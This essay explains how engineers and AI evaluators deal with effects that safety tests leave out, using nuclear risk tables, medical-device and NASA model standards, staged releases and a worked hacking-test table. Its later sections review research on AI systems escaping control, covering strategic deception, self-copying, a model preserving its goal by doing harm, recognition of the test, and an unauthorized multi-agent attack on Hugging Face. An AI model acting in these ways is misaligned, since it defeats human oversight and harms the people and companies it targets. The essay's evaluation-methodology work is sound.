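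Three panels made separate tables, and one panel then compared the results. When the experts couldn't settle a difference by argument, they kept the disputed phenomenon and gave it the highest rank any panel had proposed.

This table ranked only importance. In a later exercise on fires in nuclear plants, seven fire scientists also ranked how well each phenomenon was understood (Nowlen, Olivier and colleagues, 2008, *A Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) Exercise*). The two rankings help evaluators decide what to do next. For the small road bridge, the weight of the lorries is important and well known, so it belongs in the model. The bond between deck and girders is important but poorly known, so it needs a test. The railings matter little, so they need no further study.

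The method is well established. The NRC uses it to guide research and develop regulations, and in an exercise Hamburger documented, six experts used it to rank what was known about violent electrical arcs in power plants. Its weakness is that experts can rank only what they think of. Hanson and colleagues concede that the result remains subjective. Their panels also shared design information, simulations and experimental data, so a process missing from all of these could easily be missing from all three tables.

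Comparing independent lists can give a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose one panel lists 40 phenomena and another lists 30, of which 24 are also on the first list. The second panel found 24 of the first panel's 40, or 60 per cent. If it found the same share of all phenomena, the total is 30 / 0.6 = 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about 4 are missing. But some phenomena are easier for everyone to notice than others, so the panels tend to list the same ones. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

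*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems.

### Screening, bounding and narrowing the use

After listing an omission, evaluators have to decide whether it matters. The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson et al., 2017) counts a missing hazard as significant if considering it could change the decision. A plant operator whose probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lacks something can add it to the model, show by a bounding argument that it is too small to matter, or change the plan so that the missing part is irrelevant.

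The easiest way to deal with an omission is often to change the plan. Suppose an operator wants to change some equipment at a nuclear reactor but has never modelled accidents that happen while the reactor is shut down. The operator can restrict the change to equipment that plays no part in handling those accidents. The risk during shutdown is still unknown, but the change doesn't affect it.

An analyst can rule out some hazards without calculation, such as an avalanche at a plant in the middle of a desert. An analyst may also drop a hazard that can't occur close enough to the plant to affect it, or one that another part of the assessment already covers. The analyst has to repeat this check for each state of the plant, because a hazard that is harmless at full power may not be harmless during shutdown. Analysts are not allowed to drop an accident at this stage merely because the operators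 could probably stop it. The handbook also lists many hazards to consider, including fog, falling satellites and mussels that clog the water intake. The list makes analysts less dependent on their own imagination, but only for hazards that someone has already thought of.

If a hazard survives this screening, the analyst makes a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its risk. Drouin and colleagues warn that such estimates can distort a total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator realistically estimates that equipment failures cause 20 core melts per million years, and pessimistically estimates that fires cause 60, when the true figure for fires is 15. The total appears to be 80 instead of 35. A repair that halves the equipment failures would seem to cut the risk by an eighth, when it really cuts it by more than a quarter, so the operator might spend the money on fire doors instead.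 Drouin and colleagues therefore want decision-makers to see the separate results as well as the total.

None of this works for effects nobody has listed. For those, the handbook relies on safety margins and monitoring the plant afterwards.

### Matching the checks to the decision

Nobody can check everything equally well, so some engineering standards tie the amount of checking to what is at stake. One is V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018 for computer models of medical devices. Engineers first state the question and how the model will help answer it. They then judge how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong. If a company simulates two heart valves to choose which one to test in the laboratory, the model needs only modest validation, but it needs much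 more if the simulation replaces the laboratory test.

NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of Columbia. The 2008 version rates models from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including validation, the quality of the input data and the qualifications of the people involved. A model gets the top mark for validation only if its results agree with real-world data. Crater agreed only with tests on small debris, so it would have scored lower, and the engineers would have had to report that score along with the prediction. Managers can use such a score to judge how far to trust a model, but not to judge whether its error makes the danger look larger or smaller.

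Evaluators sometimes have hardly any measurements to compare with the final prediction. In *Probabilistic Validation Methodology for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2024) propose accepting such a prediction if the risk, with all the uncertainties included, stays safely within the regulator's limits. They have tried this on a simulation of fires in nuclear plants and are extending it to an AI system that monitors for fires. If analysts have overlooked an important source of uncertainty, they may accept a prediction they should reject.

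An AI company that uses 50 hacking exercises to choose between two drafts of a safety filter can tolerate a crude test, especially if it will test the winner again. If the score is the main reason for releasing a model to millions of people, the test has to be much better.

### Margins that grow with distance

Roy and Oberkampf widened their uncertainty range as they moved away from the tested pressures of their wind tunnel. Romero (2018) does this differently in *Real-Space Model Validation and Predictor-Corrector Extrapolation*. In his example, engineers have tested two beams that stick out from a wall at 60 °C, and the rest will be used at a somewhat higher temperature. He measures the size and direction of the model's error in the tests, then finds the change in one parameter, such as the material's stiffness, that would remove it. Then he runs both the original and the adjusted model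 at the new temperature. The difference between their predictions indicates the correction needed there, with bounds that widen as the prediction moves away from its value in the tests. An engineer can add a safety factor that grows in the same way.

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories have applied Romero's method of measuring a model's error to many real problems, but the paper demonstrates the extrapolation only on the beam. Romero says the adjusted parameter doesn't repair the model's physics, so he doesn't expect the correction to be perfect.

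The small bridge shows what can go wrong. Under the cars, the model overstated the sag by 0.2 mm in 6 mm, or about 3 per cent. Applying the same percentage to the 24 mm predicted for the lorries would lower the prediction by 0.8 mm, to 23.2 mm. But the bridge sags 36 mm when the bond fails. To cover that, the engineer would have to add the correction instead of subtracting it and make it 15 times larger, and the test with the cars gives no reason to do either.

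Testing the omitted effect directly is better. An engineer who suspects the bond can add weight in steps and stop as soon as the sag per tonne rises. In the example, the rise appears at 40 tonnes, when the loosened bridge sags 24 mm, still under the 30 mm limit. The test takes a day and some lorries, but someone must already have put the bond on the list.

### Limiting use and widening it in stages

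If some conditions can't be tested, evaluators can restrict the system to the conditions they have tested. Developers of driverless cars do this by defining an *operational design domain*, which specifies the roads, weather and traffic in which the car may drive itself. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a safety claim covers only the domain its evidence came from, and that any wider claim needs more evidence. They propose an "evaluation contract" in which evaluators state what they measured, how many opportunities it had to occur, under what conditions they measured it, and what they compared it with.

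*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes something similar for AI systems that judge people. Its "Validity Case" links each claim to its evidence and to the uses this evidence permits. If the evidence proves inadequate, the institution has to narrow the use, find more evidence or withdraw the claim. For example, if studies show that a program can detect a diabetic eye disease in photographs, a hospital may rely on it for detection but needs further evidence before letting it guide treatment.

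A developer can widen the use in stages, and the size of the steps matters. By the rule of three, *n* uses without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3/*n*. If the next stage has ten times as many uses, there could be

10*n* × 3/*n* = 30

failures before it ends. If the next stage only doubles the total, with another *n* uses, there could be 3. Small steps therefore limit the damage, provided that someone notices the failures and can still go back. They help less with failures that appear only at large scale, such as the backlog of Waymo's requests in the San Francisco power cut.

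AI developers have tried staged release too. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four steps over about nine months, starting with the smallest version, and looked for misuse along the way. But each version was more capable than the last, so a few months without observed misuse of one version were only weak evidence about the next. OpenAI also could not have withdrawn any version after release, because people could download the weights and keep their own copies.

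### What AI developers do now

Developers already set margins below the level they consider dangerous, but to know how large a margin they need, they have to forecast how fast their models will improve. Suppose a company retests its models every 100 days while it continues to train them, and measures the length of hacking task they can complete. If that length doubles every 50 days, it can grow fourfold between tests, so the company has to act when a model reaches a quarter of the dangerous length. If it doubles every 80 days, the company can wait until a model reaches 42 per cent. AISI's two token budgets gave doubling times that differed by about this much. A company that tests with too small a budget can therefore underestimate both what its models can do now and how large a margin it needs.

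External evaluation is also established practice, although its depth varies. AISI tests models from several companies, and METR has reviewed OpenAI's models and Anthropic's own assessment of sabotage risk. Outsiders have less reason to want a model to pass, but they depend on the developer for information. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on scores that OpenAI had shared. Lin and colleagues describe the same problem with driverless cars, where the operator has the best data and an interest in the result. They don't think this invalidates an operator's study, but they want its methods to be open and, where possible, an independent team to repeat it. Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular showed that hiring an outside company isn't enough.

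Safety cases for AI are less developed, and the template by Goemans and colleagues is a proposal. Anthropic's sabotage report, which METR reviewed, is closer to a safety case in use, since it presents an argument for a conclusion about a particular model and opens that argument to outside criticism. Safety cases help mainly by making people write down their assumptions. "The test network has no internet connection" would have been one line in a safety case for Anthropic's evaluations, and a reviewer could have asked who had checked it and when. But someone still has to ask, and an assumption that nobody thinks of won't be in the document.

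### A worked table for a hacking test

The company that tested version 2.0 of its model can now deal with each of its omissions. The model solved 4 of 50 exercises, under the limit of 10. The company wants to claim that a criminal without hacking expertise, spending up to $500 per attempt, couldn't use the model to break into a small business. It keeps the model's weights private.

| Omitted effect | The omission makes the model look | Evidence on its size | Action |
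|---|---|---|---|
| $500 of computing instead of $20 | Safer | On AISI's hacking tasks, recent models solved about 8 per cent more with five times the tokens | Rerun at $500 |
| Repeated attempts | Safer | Gains of 6 and 17 points on tests of mathematics and expert knowledge, none measured here | Repeat the exercises it fails |
| Professional tools and websites | Safer | gpt-oss seldom used its browser, which says little about a newer model | Add the tools and offline copies of useful sites to the rerun |
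| Further training by criminals | Safer | For gpt-oss, a gain small enough to be chance | Screen out while the weights stay private |
| Help from a human expert | Safer | Hints helped gpt-oss in networks where it otherwise scored zero | Exclude from the claim, and say so |
| Defenders | More dangerous | Anything from no effect to complete protection | Count as zero, because some small companies have none |
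| Recognition of the test | Either | Nobody has measured its effect on these exercises | Compare with more realistic versions, and report as unresolved |
| Next year's supporting software | Safer | No reliable forecast | Let the conclusion expire after six months |

The first row alone casts doubt on the claim. Raising the budget from $20 to $500 is a 25-fold increase, or two fivefold steps. If each step adds 8 per cent of the 50 exercises, the model would solve 8 more in total and reach 12, which is above the limit. This is a rough extrapolation from other models and tasks, but it shows which test to run first.

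Attempting each of the 50 exercises once, at up to $500 per attempt, costs at most $25,000. The company should include the new tools in these runs, since tools and computing may help more together than separately. If the model solves 10 or more, the company can stop, because further attempts can't lower the number solved. If it solves 9, nine more attempts at each of the other 41 would cost up to $184,500. If the company doesn't want to pay this, it can release the model only to vetted security firms and monitor their use, but it then has no grounds for the claim about criminals.

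Even a final score of 9 would leave the company with an awkward decision, because the margin would have shrunk from 6 exercises to 1, and the model's recognition of the test could affect the score by more than that. The company would also still have to work out how the score relates to real crime.

### What a margin costs

Any margin can look arbitrary, such as the choice of 10 exercises rather than 8. The factors of 10 that toxicologists use are partly a convention too. A larger margin also causes more false alarms, which harm people.

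Stating the costs makes the choice less arbitrary. Suppose that wrongly approving a system would do 50 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, and let *p* be the probability that it is unsafe. Rejecting it is better when the expected harm of approval is larger:

50*p* > 1 − *p*

which means that *p* is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If wrongly approving it would be only 4 times as harmful, the threshold is 20 per cent. People will disagree about the 50, and for a catastrophe nobody can calculate it. They can at least argue about the relative harm openly instead of hiding it in a safety factor. The probability is often the harder number, because it has to include the effects nobody listed.

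### When a realistic test would be irresponsible

Testing the gap directly is the best remedy, but for some risks it may never be possible. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself to other computers. Three of the researchers rated how well each study measured the property, how much of the property it covered, and its *external validity*, the degree to which the result holds outside the test. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 ratings of external validity. Of these, 24 were "proceed with caution", one was "insufficient", and none was "reasonable".

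Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence. The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They argue that responsible research may be unable to achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties. For example, a fully realistic test of self-copying would have to let a model try, on other people's computers, to obtain resources, avoid detection and keep spreading without help. The two self-copying studies they examined reached opposite conclusions, and neither took a model through that whole process.

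They conclude that regulators should respond to weak evidence by looking for better evidence, not by dismissing the risk. They recommend more realistic test environments, independent evaluators and monitoring after release, but warn that monitoring may come too late for the worst cases. They advise against demanding the same standard of evidence for every kind of risk, since some dangers are harder to study than others, but they don't want regulators to take resources away from risks with stronger evidence.

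A sceptic can correctly reply that a missing result is not evidence of danger. The absence of a realistic experiment would be evidence of danger only if the experiment were more likely to be missing when the danger is real than when it is not. If responsible researchers would refuse to run it in either case, its absence is not evidence of danger or of safety. Someone who put the chance of danger at 5 per cent should leave it at 5 per cent.

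The existing studies may also exaggerate the danger. In one that Uuk and colleagues reviewed, the model could preserve its goal only by doing harm, so the scenario may have tested its problem-solving more than any wish to survive. They mention critics who compare research on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, whose researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour. Their summary suggests that the lack of external validity may lead people to underestimate the real risk, but these examples show that it could also lead them to overestimate it. They also chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones. All three raters are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, though their verdict is more cautious than that affiliation might suggest.

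The sceptic has a stronger argument against lowering the standard of evidence. If a danger needs less proof because proof is hard to get, then so does any invented danger that nobody can test. How much evidence a regulator needs depends on what it wants to do. Weak evidence can justify paying for better tests, because little money is wasted if the danger turns out not to exist. Banning a useful system would do much more harm in that case, so it needs stronger evidence. Uuk and colleagues mostly recommend measures that would do little harm if the danger didn't exist.

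Their review covers models released up to mid-2025. Since then, the attack on Hugging Face has provided evidence that no responsible researcher would have set out to collect. It showed that hundreds of agents would work together against a real company without permission, but not that they would resist shutdown or try to survive outside OpenAI's computers.
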